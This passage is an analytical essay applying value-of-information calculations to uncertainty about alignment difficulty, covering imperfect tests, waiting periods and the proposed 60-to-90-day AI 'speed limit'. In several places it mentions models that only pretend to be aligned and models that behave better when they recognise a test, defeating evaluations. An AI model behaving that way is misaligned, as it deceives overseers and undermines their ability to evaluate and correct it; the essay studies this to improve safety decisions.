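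Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds of disaster, because developers can change the odds. The model's payoffs allow for this because, at the middle level of difficulty, the same problem leads to a score of 30 or 75 depending on how people tackle it.

Choices that change the level of difficulty are harder to model. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* raises the possibility that constitutional AI would be enough to align a language model but not an equally capable agent built with deep reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). A developer choosing between those designs is partly choosing the level of difficulty, so an analyst would have to treat each design as a separate action with its own payoffs.

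### Adding and removing options

The value of information depends on the available options as well as the stakes. Suppose nobody can proceed carefully, perhaps because competition is too fierce. Without information, the best plan is to proceed as now, for an expected 59 points. With perfect information, the person would proceed at the easy level and halt at the other two, for an expected 75 points, so the EVPI is 16 points.

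Bringing back the careful option lowers the EVPI to 11 points. The option works tolerably well at most levels of difficulty, so it partly replaces information. It raises the expected value without information by 12.5 points, but the expected value with perfect information by only 7.5. The person is still better off having the option. With it and no information, they can expect 71.5 points, nearly as much as the 75 they would get from perfect information without it. A high EVPI can therefore be a sign of poor options.

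If Amodei is right that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, the careful option had little value then. With these numbers, certainty about the difficulty of alignment would have been worth about 16 points, compared with 11 today.

Removing the option to halt lowers the EVPI to 5. Proceeding carefully is still the best choice without information, with an expected value of 71.5. With perfect information the expected value is only 76.5, because someone who learned that alignment was very hard could do no better than proceed carefully and score 20. The option to halt therefore adds 6 points for someone who will learn the level of difficulty before choosing, but nothing for someone who won't, because they would proceed carefully anyway.

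In general, a new option raises the EVPI if it helps an informed person more than an uninformed one. Halting does this because it is a poor plan on average but the best plan in one case.

Aron argues that clear evidence of difficulty would justify a long-term halt that is too risky to aim for while the question is open. Martin similarly expects that demonstrating a pessimistic scenario would build the motivation to stop. If a halt is impossible today but proof of difficulty would make it possible, perfect information is worth 11 points, rather than the 5 calculated from today's options.

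The additional 6 points depend on convincing other people, because a company that privately learned that alignment was very hard could not stop its competitors. Hubinger says one reason to build "model organisms", AI systems that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them, is to convince others. These systems can show people that the problem is real even if they teach researchers nothing about how to solve it. Governments might still fail to achieve a halt after seeing the proof. If their chance of success were only one in three, the option would add 2 points instead of 6, and the EVPI would be 7.

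### Learning part of the answer

A study is more likely to answer one question about difficulty than to settle the whole matter. The expected value of *partial perfect information* (EVPPI) is the expected gain from learning one part of what is unknown for certain, with the rest still unknown:

EVPPI = E[max E(V | answer)] − max E(V)

The inner expectation is the value of an action given the answer, and the outer one averages over the possible answers.

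Suppose a study could show only whether alignment is very hard. There is a 20% chance that it is, and the person would then halt and gain 30 points over proceeding carefully. If it isn't, the probabilities of the easy and middle levels rise to 0.625 and 0.375. Proceeding carefully is then worth about 84 points and proceeding as now about 74, so the person keeps to the careful plan. The EVPPI is 0.2 × 30 = 6 points.

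Suppose a study could show only whether alignment is easy. There is a 50% chance that it is, in which case the person gains 10 points by switching from the careful plan to proceeding as now. If it isn't easy, the middle level has a probability of 0.6 and the very hard level 0.4. Proceeding carefully is then worth 53 points and halting 50, so the person again keeps to the careful plan. The EVPPI is 0.5 × 10 = 5 points.

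These two values add up to the full EVPI of 11 because the careful plan is best at the middle level and remains best after a "no" to either question, so each study corrects a different mistake. This depends on the particular numbers used here. Without the careful option, learning whether alignment is easy is worth 16 points, the entire EVPI, because a person who learned that it wasn't easy would halt, which is right at both remaining levels. Learning whether it is very hard is worth 10. Together they come to 26, more than the 16 points available, because both studies could prevent the same mistake.

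The sum of the two studies' separate values can also be less than the value of doing both. Suppose the careful option is available again, along with a crash programme on a single technique that scores 40 at the easy level, 80 at the middle level and 10 at the very hard level. The crash programme is the best plan only for someone who knows that alignment is neither easy nor very hard. Neither study alone would establish that, so their separate values stay at 6 and 5, but together they are worth 12.5.

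The EVPPI for learning whether alignment is easy also shows what the two-world model leaves out. An analyst who treated the middle and very hard levels as a single hard world would value certainty at 5 points, less than half the true figure. Halting would never look best, because halting scores 50 in that combined world and proceeding carefully scores 53.

Some evidence rules out a middle level of difficulty but leaves both extremes possible. Anthropic expected that if its work on supervising AI went well, its models would appear aligned even on very hard tests. This could mean that the scenario was very optimistic, or that it was one of the most pessimistic and the models were only pretending to be aligned. In the three-level model, this is like learning only whether alignment is at the middle level. There is a 0.7 probability that it isn't, in which case proceeding as now is worth about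 71.4 points and proceeding carefully is worth 70. The person would then speed up, so the expected gain from the evidence is one point.

The other 10 points come from telling the extremes apart. Anthropic thought this would be nearly impossible with other approaches and "merely very difficult" with interpretability. Telling them apart is also likely to be expensive. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* estimates that the cost of checking whether a system is aligned rises exponentially with the level of difficulty, and warns that near the top even long, realistic trials combined with interpretability may give false reassurance.

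### When no answer would change the plan

Perfect information can also be worth nothing. Suppose again that halting is not an option, and that proceeding as now scores 88 at the easy level instead of 100, because developers in a hurry sometimes botch methods that would have worked. Hubinger thinks failure is possible even if alignment only requires removing faults that are easy to detect, though he doesn't expect it. Proceeding carefully then has the highest score at every level: 90 against 88, 75 against 30, and 20 against 0. The person is still unsure how hard alignment is, but would proceed carefully whatever they learned, so the EVPI is zero. The same is true whenever one option is at least as good as the others at every level the person considers possible.

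Amodei's position is close to this. He wants AI companies to proceed more slowly but considers stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable". He believes AI can be built safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That commitment keeps stopping an option for Anthropic, so learning that alignment is very hard could still change what the company does. On these numbers, it would be worth 6 points if everyone else stopped too, but almost nothing if other companies carried on and the outcome still scored about 20.

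## How much of that value survives when the evidence is noisy?

Developers and governments can only run tests of alignment difficulty that are sometimes wrong, and the value of a test depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. A simple test gives either an alarm, which points to the hard world, or a clean result, which points to the easy one. The test's *sensitivity* is the probability of an alarm in the hard world, and its *specificity* is the probability of a clean result in the easy world. Low sensitivity means missed warnings, and low specificity means false alarms. The accuracy figures in these examples are invented, like the payoffs, because nobody knows the sensitivity or specificity of a real test of how hard alignment will be.

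### What one test is worth

Someone in the base example who puts the probability of the hard world at 0.2 plans to proceed and expects 80 points. Suppose they can first run a strong test, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. Out of 100 worlds that look the same to this person, 20 are hard and 80 are easy. The test raises an alarm in 16 of the hard worlds and 8 of the easy ones. By Bayes' rule,

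probability of the hard world after an alarm = p × sensitivity ÷ (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)) = 16 ÷ 24 = 0.67

After a clean result, the probability is 4 in 76, or about 0.05. The threshold for delaying is 0.25, so the person delays after an alarm and proceeds after a clean result.

A clean result leaves the plan as it was, so all of the test's value comes from the 24 worlds with an alarm. In 16 of them, the person avoids a loss of 60 by delaying. In the other 8, they give up 20 points for nothing. The average over all 100 worlds is (16 × 60 − 8 × 20) ÷ 100, or 8 points. For anyone whose default is to proceed, the general formula is

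EVSI = the larger of 0 and p × sensitivity × 60 − (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × 20

The zero is there because the person can always ignore the test. If acting on the alarms would do more harm than good, they carry on as planned and lose only the cost of running the test.

Perfect information would be worth 12 points to this person, so the strong test provides two-thirds of that value. Missed warnings account for 2.4 of the 4 lost points, and false alarms account for the other 1.6.

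For any number of states, actions and results, the formula is

EVSI = E[max E(V | result)] − max E(V)

This is the EVPPI formula with a fallible result in place of a certain answer. Jackson and colleagues define the EVSI as the expected benefit of collecting a specific dataset, for instance one of a given size, so there is no EVSI for alignment testing in general.

Medical statisticians use almost the same expression to judge whether a risk score helps doctors decide whom to treat. Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation*, write the net benefit of using a score as

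net benefit = p × sensitivity − (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × z ÷ (1 − z)

where p is the share of patients who will have the illness and z is the risk at which doctors start treating. The last factor is an exchange rate between the two kinds of mistake. A doctor who starts prescribing statins at a 10% risk of heart disease counts the benefit of treating one person who would have fallen ill as equal to the harm of treating nine who would not, so the factor is 1/9. With z at the base example's threshold of 0.25, the factor is 1/3, and multiplying the net benefit by 60 gives the EVSI formula for someone who plans to proceed.

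### Tests that change nothing

A weak test, right 60% of the time in either world, is worth only 0.8 points to the same person. An alarm raises their probability of the hard world from 0.2 to 0.27, just over the threshold, so they should delay. But they lose nearly as much from false alarms as they gain from correct ones.

A very weak test, right 55% of the time in either world, is worth nothing for this decision. It provides some evidence, but an alarm raises the probability only to 0.23, and the person still proceeds. If a law forced a delay after every alarm from this test, the person would be 0.6 points worse off on average than if they had never run it.

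Someone who already plans to delay needs a different formula. They gain 20 points when a clean result lets them proceed in the easy world, and they lose 60 when a clean result misleads them in the hard one:

EVSI = the larger of 0 and (1 − p) × specificity × 20 − p × (1 − sensitivity) × 60

At p = 0.4, the strong test is worth 10.8 − 4.8 = 6 points by this formula, half of the EVPI.

Certainty is worth up to 12 points both to someone who puts the probability of the hard world at 0.2 and to someone who puts it at 0.4, but they can value the same imperfect test very differently. A quiet test, with a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.95, seldom raises an alarm in either world. At p = 0.2 it is worth 3.6 − 0.8 = 2.8 points, because an alarm, though rare, raises the probability of the hard world to 0.6, which is enough to justify delaying. At p = 0.4 it is worth nothing. The person is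 already delaying, so an alarm wouldn't change their plan. A clean result wouldn't change it either, because 70% of hard worlds also produce one, so it lowers the probability of the hard world only to 0.33.

A test that raises alarms easily has the opposite profile. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.3, it is worth 2.4 points to the person at 0.4 and 0.2 to the person at 0.2. Few systems pass, but those that do probably deserve to. If Hubinger is right that today's models would look well aligned in both hard and easy worlds, then current audits are closer to the quiet test, and people who already want to slow down are right not to change their minds because of good results.

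The formulas also show that people who plan to proceed gain more from reducing false alarms, while people who plan to delay gain more from reducing missed warnings. For someone with a prior of 0.2 using the strong test, one more percentage point of specificity adds 0.16 points and one more of sensitivity adds 0.12. At 0.4, a percentage point of sensitivity adds 0.24 and one of specificity adds 0.12. False alarms matter more to people who proceed, even though they are the ones exposed to catastrophe, because below the threshold the hard world is so unlikely that false alarms are more frequent than missed warnings, by enough to outweigh the smaller loss from each one.

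### The condition for any value at all

Odds make it easier to see when a test is useless. A probability of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and the threshold of 0.25 means odds of 1 to 3, or 0.33. In this form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* of a result is its probability in the hard world divided by its probability in the easy world. For an alarm, this is sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity). For a clean result, it is (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity.

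A test has value only if at least one of its results can move the odds across the threshold. Someone who plans to proceed needs an alarm with a likelihood ratio above the threshold odds divided by their prior odds. Someone who plans to delay needs a clean result with a likelihood ratio below that quotient. At p = 0.2 the quotient is 0.33 ÷ 0.25, or about 1.33, so an alarm from the weak test (ratio 1.5) can change the plan, but one from the very weak test (1.22) can't. At p = 0.4 the quotient is 0.5, so the quiet test's clean result (0.74) can't change the plan.

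Each test therefore has a range of priors in which it is worth something, and outside that range it is worth nothing.

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | An alarm multiplies the odds by | A clean result multiplies the odds by | Priors at which it has value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.8 | 0.9 | 8 | 0.22 | 0.04 to 0.60 |
| Weak | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Very weak | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.22 | 0.82 | 0.21 to 0.29 |
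| Quiet | 0.3 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.74 | 0.05 to 0.31 |

Perfect information has some value to anyone who isn't certain, but an imperfect test has value only to people near enough to the threshold, and that range narrows as the test gets less accurate. At the threshold, any test that does better than chance has value. Its EVSI there is 15 × (sensitivity + specificity − 1), or 10.5 points for the strong test and 1.5 for the very weak one.

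This gives a fairly charitable explanation of why people at the two ends of the alignment debate ignore each other's evidence. Someone who gives the hard world a probability of 0.02 would raise it to only 0.14 after an alarm from the strong test, and would still proceed. Someone at 0.9 would lower it to 0.67 after a clean result, and would still delay. These are sizeable shifts in belief, but researchers would need better tests, or more of them, to change either person's decision.

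### How many runs to buy

Repeating a test can make up for its weakness. Suppose the person at 0.2 can run the strong test several times, and the runs are independent, so that in a given world the result of one run doesn't affect the chances of any result in the next. They decide in advance how many runs to do, then do whatever the combined results favour. Each run costs 1 point. The *expected net benefit of sampling* is the EVSI minus the total cost of the runs.

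| Runs | Delay after | EVSI | Cost | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | an alarm | 8.00 | 1 | 7.00 |
| 2 | at least one alarm | 8.48 | 2 | 6.48 |
| 3 | at least two alarms | 10.30 | 3 | 7.30 |
| 4 | at least two alarms | 10.84 | 4 | 6.84 |

The person does best to buy three runs. More runs would keep raising the EVSI toward 12, but a fourth adds only about half a point, which is less than it costs.

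The second run adds little value. If the two results disagree, the probability of the hard world is 0.31, which is still above the threshold, so a single alarm is enough to justify delay. The chance of missing a hard world falls from 20% to 4%, but the chance of a false alarm nearly doubles, from 10% to 19%. The third run breaks the tie and adds 1.8 points, mostly by cutting the chance of a false alarm to about 3%. Someone who bought runs one at a time, stopping when the next wasn't worth its cost, would stop after the first and miss the better plan of buying three.

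The person does better still by running the test twice and adding a third run only when the first two results differ. This leads to the same choices as always running it three times. The first two results differ about 21% of the time, so the average number of runs is 2.2 and the expected net benefit is about 8.1 points.

A series of studies can be worth running even if no single one could change the decision. One run of the very weak test is worth nothing at p = 0.2, but two runs together are worth 0.4 points, because two alarms in a row multiply the odds by about 1.5, which is enough to change the plan. Runs that share a flaw add less than independent ones.

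When one mistake is much worse than the other, it can take several results in a row to change a plan. In Bostrom's now-or-never model, the threshold is 0.97, so someone who puts the risk at 0.2 would launch, and would give up on superintelligence only after the strong test raised three alarms in a row. Someone who counts future generations, and thinks delay carries a 1% risk of extinction from another cause, has a threshold of 0.01. At 0.2 they would delay, and would proceed only after three clean results in a row. One or two runs would therefore be worth nothing to either person. Three runs would be worth about 3 life-years under Bostrom's payoffs, where certainty is worth 8, and about half the value of certainty to the person who counts future generations.

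### A curve from medicine

The same flattening appears in an example with real data. Sadatsafavi and colleagues asked how many American patients researchers should study before trusting a formula that predicts who will die within 30 days of a heart attack. They fitted the formula to 17,796 patients from other countries and supposed they had data on only 500 Americans. If doctors treat anyone whose risk is above 2%, data on another 1,000 patients have an EVSI of 0.00101 per patient, in units of patients correctly identified as high risk. The United States has about 800,000 heart attacks a year, so that is 806 more correct identifications annually. The EVSI curve is nearly flat beyond about 4,000 patients.

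Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024), in *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, a preprint of the same study, put the EVPI at 0.00125 per patient. Studying the 1,000 patients therefore captures about 80% of the value of a study of unlimited size. But if doctors treat only people whose risk is above 5% or 10%, the EVPI is zero, and so is the EVSI of a study of any size, because data from the 500 patients already left practically no doubt that using the formula was the best choice.

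Their curve is smooth because each extra patient contributes a tiny amount. With a handful of yes-or-no tests, the value rises in uneven steps. Medical researchers can also decide more easily when to stop, since they can compare the cost of recruiting patients with a benefit that recurs 800,000 times a year. Even so, Sadatsafavi and colleagues left the benefit in units of patients and proposed no rule for choosing a study's size, because converting everything into money would take a much larger analysis. For alignment, the comparison requires putting a value on time, which is harder than valuing recruitment.

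### Paying in time

The single point deducted for each run could represent a delay. Suppose the wait in the base example lasts five years, so that its 20-point loss in the easy world is 4 points a year. A test that holds everything up for three months then loses 1 point, but only if the person goes on to proceed in the easy world. After an alarm they would have waited anyway, so the test takes up part of that wait. With the strong test at p = 0.2, the chance of being in the easy world and getting a clean result is 0.72, so the expected loss from a three-month test is 0.72 points, against an EVSI of 8. On these numbers, the strong test would be worth waiting for unless it took longer than about 2.8 years.

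The other way to learn is to carry on and see what happens. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) presents an economic model that includes both. In *learning by doing*, a firm learns about a technology by scaling it up, which risks irreversibly entrenching something dangerous. In *learning by waiting*, the firm holds the technology at its current scale and learns more as time passes, which postpones the benefits. The two can depend on each other. For example, some side effects become visible only after people have used a technology at scale for long enough.

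In the base example, suppose the strong test requires a year's wait, which leaves it worth 5.1 points at p = 0.2 and 3.8 at p = 0.4. The developer could instead learn by doing, building the more capable system without delay and testing it directly with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95. In the hard world, this carries a one-in-three chance of catastrophe before the result arrives. Learning by doing is then worth 6.8 points at p = 0.2 and 2.6 at p = 0.4, so it is the better choice at 0.2, while waiting is better at 0.4.

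They differ because they would have acted differently without a test. The person at 0.2 was going to proceed anyway, so building the system adds no danger for them. The person at 0.4 was going to delay, so for them all of that danger is new. This may partly explain why people who expect alignment to be easy think the way to study powerful systems is to build them, while people who expect it to be hard regard such experiments as reckless.

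Koh and Sanguanmoo mainly study how a regulator should treat a firm that gains more than society does if the technology turns out well, or suffers less if it turns out badly. The firm may also know more than the regulator. They prove that the policy that does best in the worst case is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on the scale of the technology that the regulator updates as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself. The firm may go slower, and if it does so because it has private reasons for caution, society does at least as well as at the limit.

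If scaling up cannot be reversed, going slower has what economists call an *option value*, because a firm that holds back today can still stop tomorrow if the news is bad. If the news is good, the firm will have given up some benefits in the meantime. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that the speed limit is the only policy with this worst-case guarantee that a regulator would never later have reason to replace.

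The speed limit is still the best policy in an extension of the model where waiting gives people time to make a dangerous technology safe as well as to find out whether it is dangerous. The time to make the technology safer also made delay so valuable in Bostrom's timing model, where research cut the risk each year. The proofs don't establish how tight the cap should be for AI, and the model has one firm and one regulator, with no foreign competitor beyond the regulator's reach.

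### The proposal to wait 60 to 90 days

In November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a speed limit for AI research. Under such a law, a company that had trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. A qualified government agency could make the wait much longer. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building their own successors, one after another, without people understanding or intervening. Amodei thinks AI can't yet do this but may be able to soon.

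Most of the wait's value as a source of evidence depends on whether a useful test can finish within it. Suppose the base payoffs applied to the decision to let a new model help build the next one, and a run of the strong test took 20 days. A 60-day wait would leave time for three runs in succession, worth 10.3 points at p = 0.2, while a 14-day wait would leave time for none. If a run took 14 days instead, the 14-day wait would leave time for one run, worth 8 points. Amodei's outline would also require risk assessments and outside testing of frontier models, which could supply the tests.

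Anthropic has adopted the 14 days for itself as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between this and Amodei's own recommendation to the pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety and security by then. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's terms, much of this time went to reducing the danger, and it did less to reveal how hard alignment is.

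Forecasters expect the waiting period to slow AI progress only a little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and generously assumed that the wait applied to every incremental improvement from January 2027. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week postponement of training would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland suspects this is a slight underestimate.

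Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by about 37 days. They attribute this to researchers carrying on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their agreement with Lifland is weaker support than it looks, because both used the same group's model and so share its assumptions.

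If these forecasts are right, a 126-day delay loses only 1.4 points in the easy world, at 4 points a year. Someone at 0.2 who used that time to run the strong test would lose about 1 point in expectation and gain evidence worth 8. With only the weak test, they would lose about 0.7 points for evidence worth 0.8, which barely justifies waiting. So the case for a short wait depends on the quality of the tests that people run during it.

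A short wait is much less useful for gaining time to find solutions. Gould and Bostock point out that the current proposals would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei had in mind in September.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds even the principle inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and reads Anthropic's 14 days as an offer to slow down to 85, when he wants the driver to stop. The comparison is unfair to a developer with good tests, who can see some way ahead, but it does identify an assumption in the EVSI formulas, that an alarm comes while there is still time to act on it. The alarm is worth 60 points only if that assumption holds.

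Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, because he doubts that researchers will know with high confidence how to align superintelligence within a year or two. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If alignment needs many more years of work, a few months of testing might establish that it is hard, but developers would still need a way to get enough time to do the work.

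## When does the cap hold, and when does it fail?

The EVPI lets people rule out a study before anyone designs it. If certainty is worth 12 points, a study that uses up 13 points of value is not worth running, however accurate it is. This reasoning assumes that no imperfect test is worth more than certainty. The proof of that is short, but it relies on assumptions that alignment research often violates.

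### Why a test is worth between zero and the EVPI

A test cannot have negative value for someone who is free to ignore it. For example, the person at p = 0.2 who uses the strong test (sensitivity 0.8, specificity 0.9) has a posterior of 0.67 after an alarm and 0.05 after a clean result. Weighted by the chance of each result, these average 0.2, the same as the prior. The posteriors from any test average to the prior, so if the person proceeded whatever the result, they would still expect 80 points. Picking the better action after each result does at least as well.

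A test also cannot be worth more than certainty. In the hard world, the strong test leads the person to delay 80% of the time and proceed 20% of the time, for an average of 48 points. Delaying every time would score 60, and no mixture of actions can beat the best one. In the easy world the test gives an average of 98 points, against 100 for always proceeding. Over both worlds, the person expects 88 points with the test and 92 with certainty. Subtracting the 80 they expect without information leaves 8 and 12. The same steps work for any number of worlds, actions and results, so

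0 ≤ EVSI ≤ EVPI

Philosophers know the lower limit as Good's theorem, after I. J. Good, whose 1967 proof compares choosing an action now with choosing from the same actions after learning the answer to a question. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, also think the theorem may be false, even for information that is free and reliable. They would replace "look before you leap" with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question, and to look only as a way of doing that.

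In the alignment case, the proof assumes a single decision maker who knows how accurate the test is, can act on the result or ignore it, and receives the payoffs in the table. It also assumes that the research does not change how hard alignment is.

The cap doesn't strictly require a single prior, which helps with Aron's worry about Knightian uncertainty. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers people who hold a range of priors and judge each plan by its worst expected value across that range. Free information never makes them worse off if they can commit in advance to a plan that ignores it, but it can if they have to act on the result.

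### Research that makes alignment easier

The cap applies only to the value of what a study reveals. Suppose a research programme could turn the hard world into the easy one by finding methods that work there. Someone at p = 0.2 would then proceed and score 100 in either world, 20 points more than they expect now. Knowing for certain which world they were in would be worth only 12 points, because if they learned that alignment is hard, they could do no better than delay and score 60.

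A programme with some chance of success is worth that chance times 20 points. At this prior, a 60% chance of solving the problem is therefore worth as much as perfect information, and a 40% chance as much as the strong test. Aron's case for studying difficulty first therefore depends on measuring difficulty taking considerably fewer resources than solving the problem, or being more likely to succeed.

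Someone who is already delaying also needs to know that the solution works. At p = 0.4, a solution they can trust is worth 28 points, because it lets them switch from delaying to proceeding. If they can't tell whether it works, they keep delaying and gain only 8, so for cautious people most of a solution's value comes from the evidence that it works.

Some research finds out whether a solution exists by trying to produce it. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, imagined an alloy with such a high melting point that it would make thermonuclear power extremely cheap. Anyone who made the alloy would have it and would also have proved that it was possible. But if nobody made it, people could not tell whether it was impossible or whether they had not yet found the recipe. A search for better alignment methods is similar. Success would provide the methods and show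 that they exist, while failure would leave people somewhat more pessimistic but still unsure.

Interpretability is harder to classify. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) groups it with model evaluations as work that does not itself align a system but might stop people from building or releasing a misaligned one. At level 6 of Martin's ten, however, looking inside a system for signs of deception is part of aligning it. Both descriptions can be right. The cap applies if interpretability reveals that a model is deceptive and the developer shelves it, but not if the developer uses the finding to train a model that isn't deceptive.

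Splitting the credit between a programme's information and its chance of a solution takes some care, because both can prevent some of the same catastrophes. Suppose an interpretability programme would produce the strong test and also have a one-in-four chance of turning the hard world into the easy one. At p = 0.2, the test alone is worth 8 points and the chance of a solution alone is worth 5, but together they are worth 10.5 rather than 13.

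If the search for a solution comes first, it adds 5 points. It also lowers the probability of the hard world to 0.15, and at that probability the test adds 5.5. If the test comes first, it adds 8 points and the search adds only 2.5. Neither order is the correct one. Averaging the two gives the Shapley value from game theory, which is 6.75 points for the test and 3.75 for the search. A funder deciding whether to back the whole programme can skip the averaging and use the total of 10.5. A funder who already has a good test should count only the 2.5 points that the search would add.

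The cap still limits the informational part. At a probability of 0.15, certainty is worth 9 points, so the programme could be worth at most 14, even with a perfect test. This exceeds the original cap of 12 only because the programme might change the difficulty.

### One answer, many decisions

EVPI is the value of an answer for one decision, but people may use the same answer for many decisions, so health economists multiply it by the number of patients affected. *An economic evaluation of adaptive e-learning devices to promote weight loss* puts the EVPI at between £11 and £506 a person, depending on how much the health service is willing to pay for an extra year of healthy life. About 308,000 people in the UK become obese each year. At £20,000 for each healthy year, the total EVPI for everyone who becomes obese over two years is almost £33 million, or roughly £55 a person.

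A study's value depends heavily on how long its answer stays useful. In the same evaluation, a further trial of how well the treatment works could be worth £37 million to £170 million, but only £8 million to £36 million if the answer stays useful for two years. The tutorial *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* reports that analysts typically assume an answer stays useful for 5 to 15 years, and treats the figure as a proxy for unpredictable changes such as price cuts and new treatments. A finding about today's alignment methods could become outdated much sooner, since developers may replace the methods within a year or two.

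Suppose a developer faces the base decision for each of four successive models, and alignment is equally hard each time. If proceeding in the hard world ends everything, the EVPI at p = 0.2 is 4 × 12 = 48 points. The strong test is worth 32 points, so it could be worth running even if it lowered the payoff by 25, about twice the 12 points that certainty is worth for a single model.

But if the developer survives the first failure and learns from it that alignment is hard, it will delay the other three models without needing a study, and the EVPI is only 12 points, the same as for one decision. People like Garriga-Alonso, who expect developers to learn from repeated failures, should therefore value early information less than people like Bensinger and colleagues, who expect the first serious failure to be unrecoverable.

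### Overrating a test

The lower limit can fail if the decision maker is wrong about the test. At p = 0.4 the quiet test (sensitivity 0.3, specificity 0.95) is worth nothing, because the person delays whatever the result. If they believe its sensitivity is 0.8, they think a clean result lowers the probability of a hard world to 0.12, so they proceed after one. Compared with delaying, they gain 20 points in the 57% of cases where the result is clean and the world is easy, and lose 60 in the 28% where it is clean and the world is hard. The test is now worth 11.4 − 16.8 = −5.4 points, though they believe it is worth 6.6.

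This mistake is easy to make with AI systems, because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test lowers the test's sensitivity without the tester noticing.

Someone at p = 0.2 who overrates the quiet test in the same way is harmed much less. They were going to proceed anyway, so a clean result changes nothing, and they still correctly delay after an alarm. The test is worth 2.8 points to them even though they expect 8.8, so their only risk is giving up more than 2.8 points to get it. Underrating a test is also fairly harmless, because a person who wrongly dismisses the strong test misses the 8 points it would have brought them but is no worse off than before it existed.

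Even accurate information can hurt someone who uses it badly. *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments* (2019) models the maintenance of a deteriorating system whose managers follow simple rules for which repair to make in which condition. Replacing their slightly noisy inspections with perfect ones, free of charge, raised the expected lifetime cost. Under the best possible maintenance policy, free improvements to inspections never raise that cost.

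### When someone else acts on the result

The people who run a test often don't make the decision. Suppose a developer assigns a loss of 20 points to delaying in the easy world and the same loss to proceeding in the hard world, because other people would suffer most of a catastrophe. It then delays if the probability of the hard world is above 0.5, while society's threshold is 0.25. If that probability is 0.6, the developer delays, as society would want.

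Suppose the developer has a test with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.6. After a clean result, the probability of the hard world is 0.43 and the developer proceeds. In 24% of all cases, it proceeds correctly and society gains 20 points. In 18%, it proceeds and causes a catastrophe, and society loses 60. On average, the test leaves society 6 points worse off, although the developer, by its own measure, gains 1.2.

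Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, prove exactly when this can happen. Better evidence is sure to do no harm only if society's expected loss from the developer's choices, plotted against the probability of the hard world, forms a concave curve, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes above it. In the example, the expected loss is 8 points at a probability of 0.6, where the developer delays. The test moves the probability to 0.43, where the developer proceeds and the expected loss is about 26, or to 0.72, where it delays and the expected loss is about 6. Weighted by the chance of each result, these losses average 14, which is 6 more than without the test. If the developer used society's threshold, the curve would be concave and no accurate evidence could raise the expected loss. Iqbal and Rainforth show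 that acting on a mistaken view of the test is a special case of the same problem.

They recommend choosing the experiment with its users in mind. If the experimenter doesn't know which rule the users will follow, it can choose the design that does best either on average over the plausible rules or in the worst case. A safety institute that expected this developer to act on its results could run a test that raises alarms easily, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.3. That test would be worth 0.6 points to society, while the other makes society 6 points worse off. A perfect test would be worth 8 points each to society and the developer, because they disagree only about what to do when they are unsure.

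Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, reach a similar conclusion about delegating decisions to an AI system. Delegating every decision makes sense only if the system's values nearly match one's own, but delegating particular kinds of decision can make sense even if the values differ a good deal. By the same reasoning, society could safely leave the decision to this developer when the evidence is clear, but should want a say when it isn't.

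The upper limit can also fail, this time to society's benefit. At p = 0.4 society would delay, so its own EVPI is 12 points. The developer, whose threshold is 0.5, would proceed. Giving the developer the strong test is worth 18 points to society, more than that EVPI, because in most hard worlds the test stops the developer from proceeding when society would have delayed anyway. Certainty is worth 24 points, measured against what the developer would otherwise do. An analyst who assumes that the people in charge already have the best plan for society will undervalue warnings to people who don't.

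### Does safety research license riskier deployment?

Some people worry that safety work makes AI more dangerous by encouraging companies to release it. Economists call the general pattern risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* gives the standard example, Sam Peltzman's 1975 finding that American drivers largely offset the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. In principle, riskier use can offset some, all or more than all of a safety gain.

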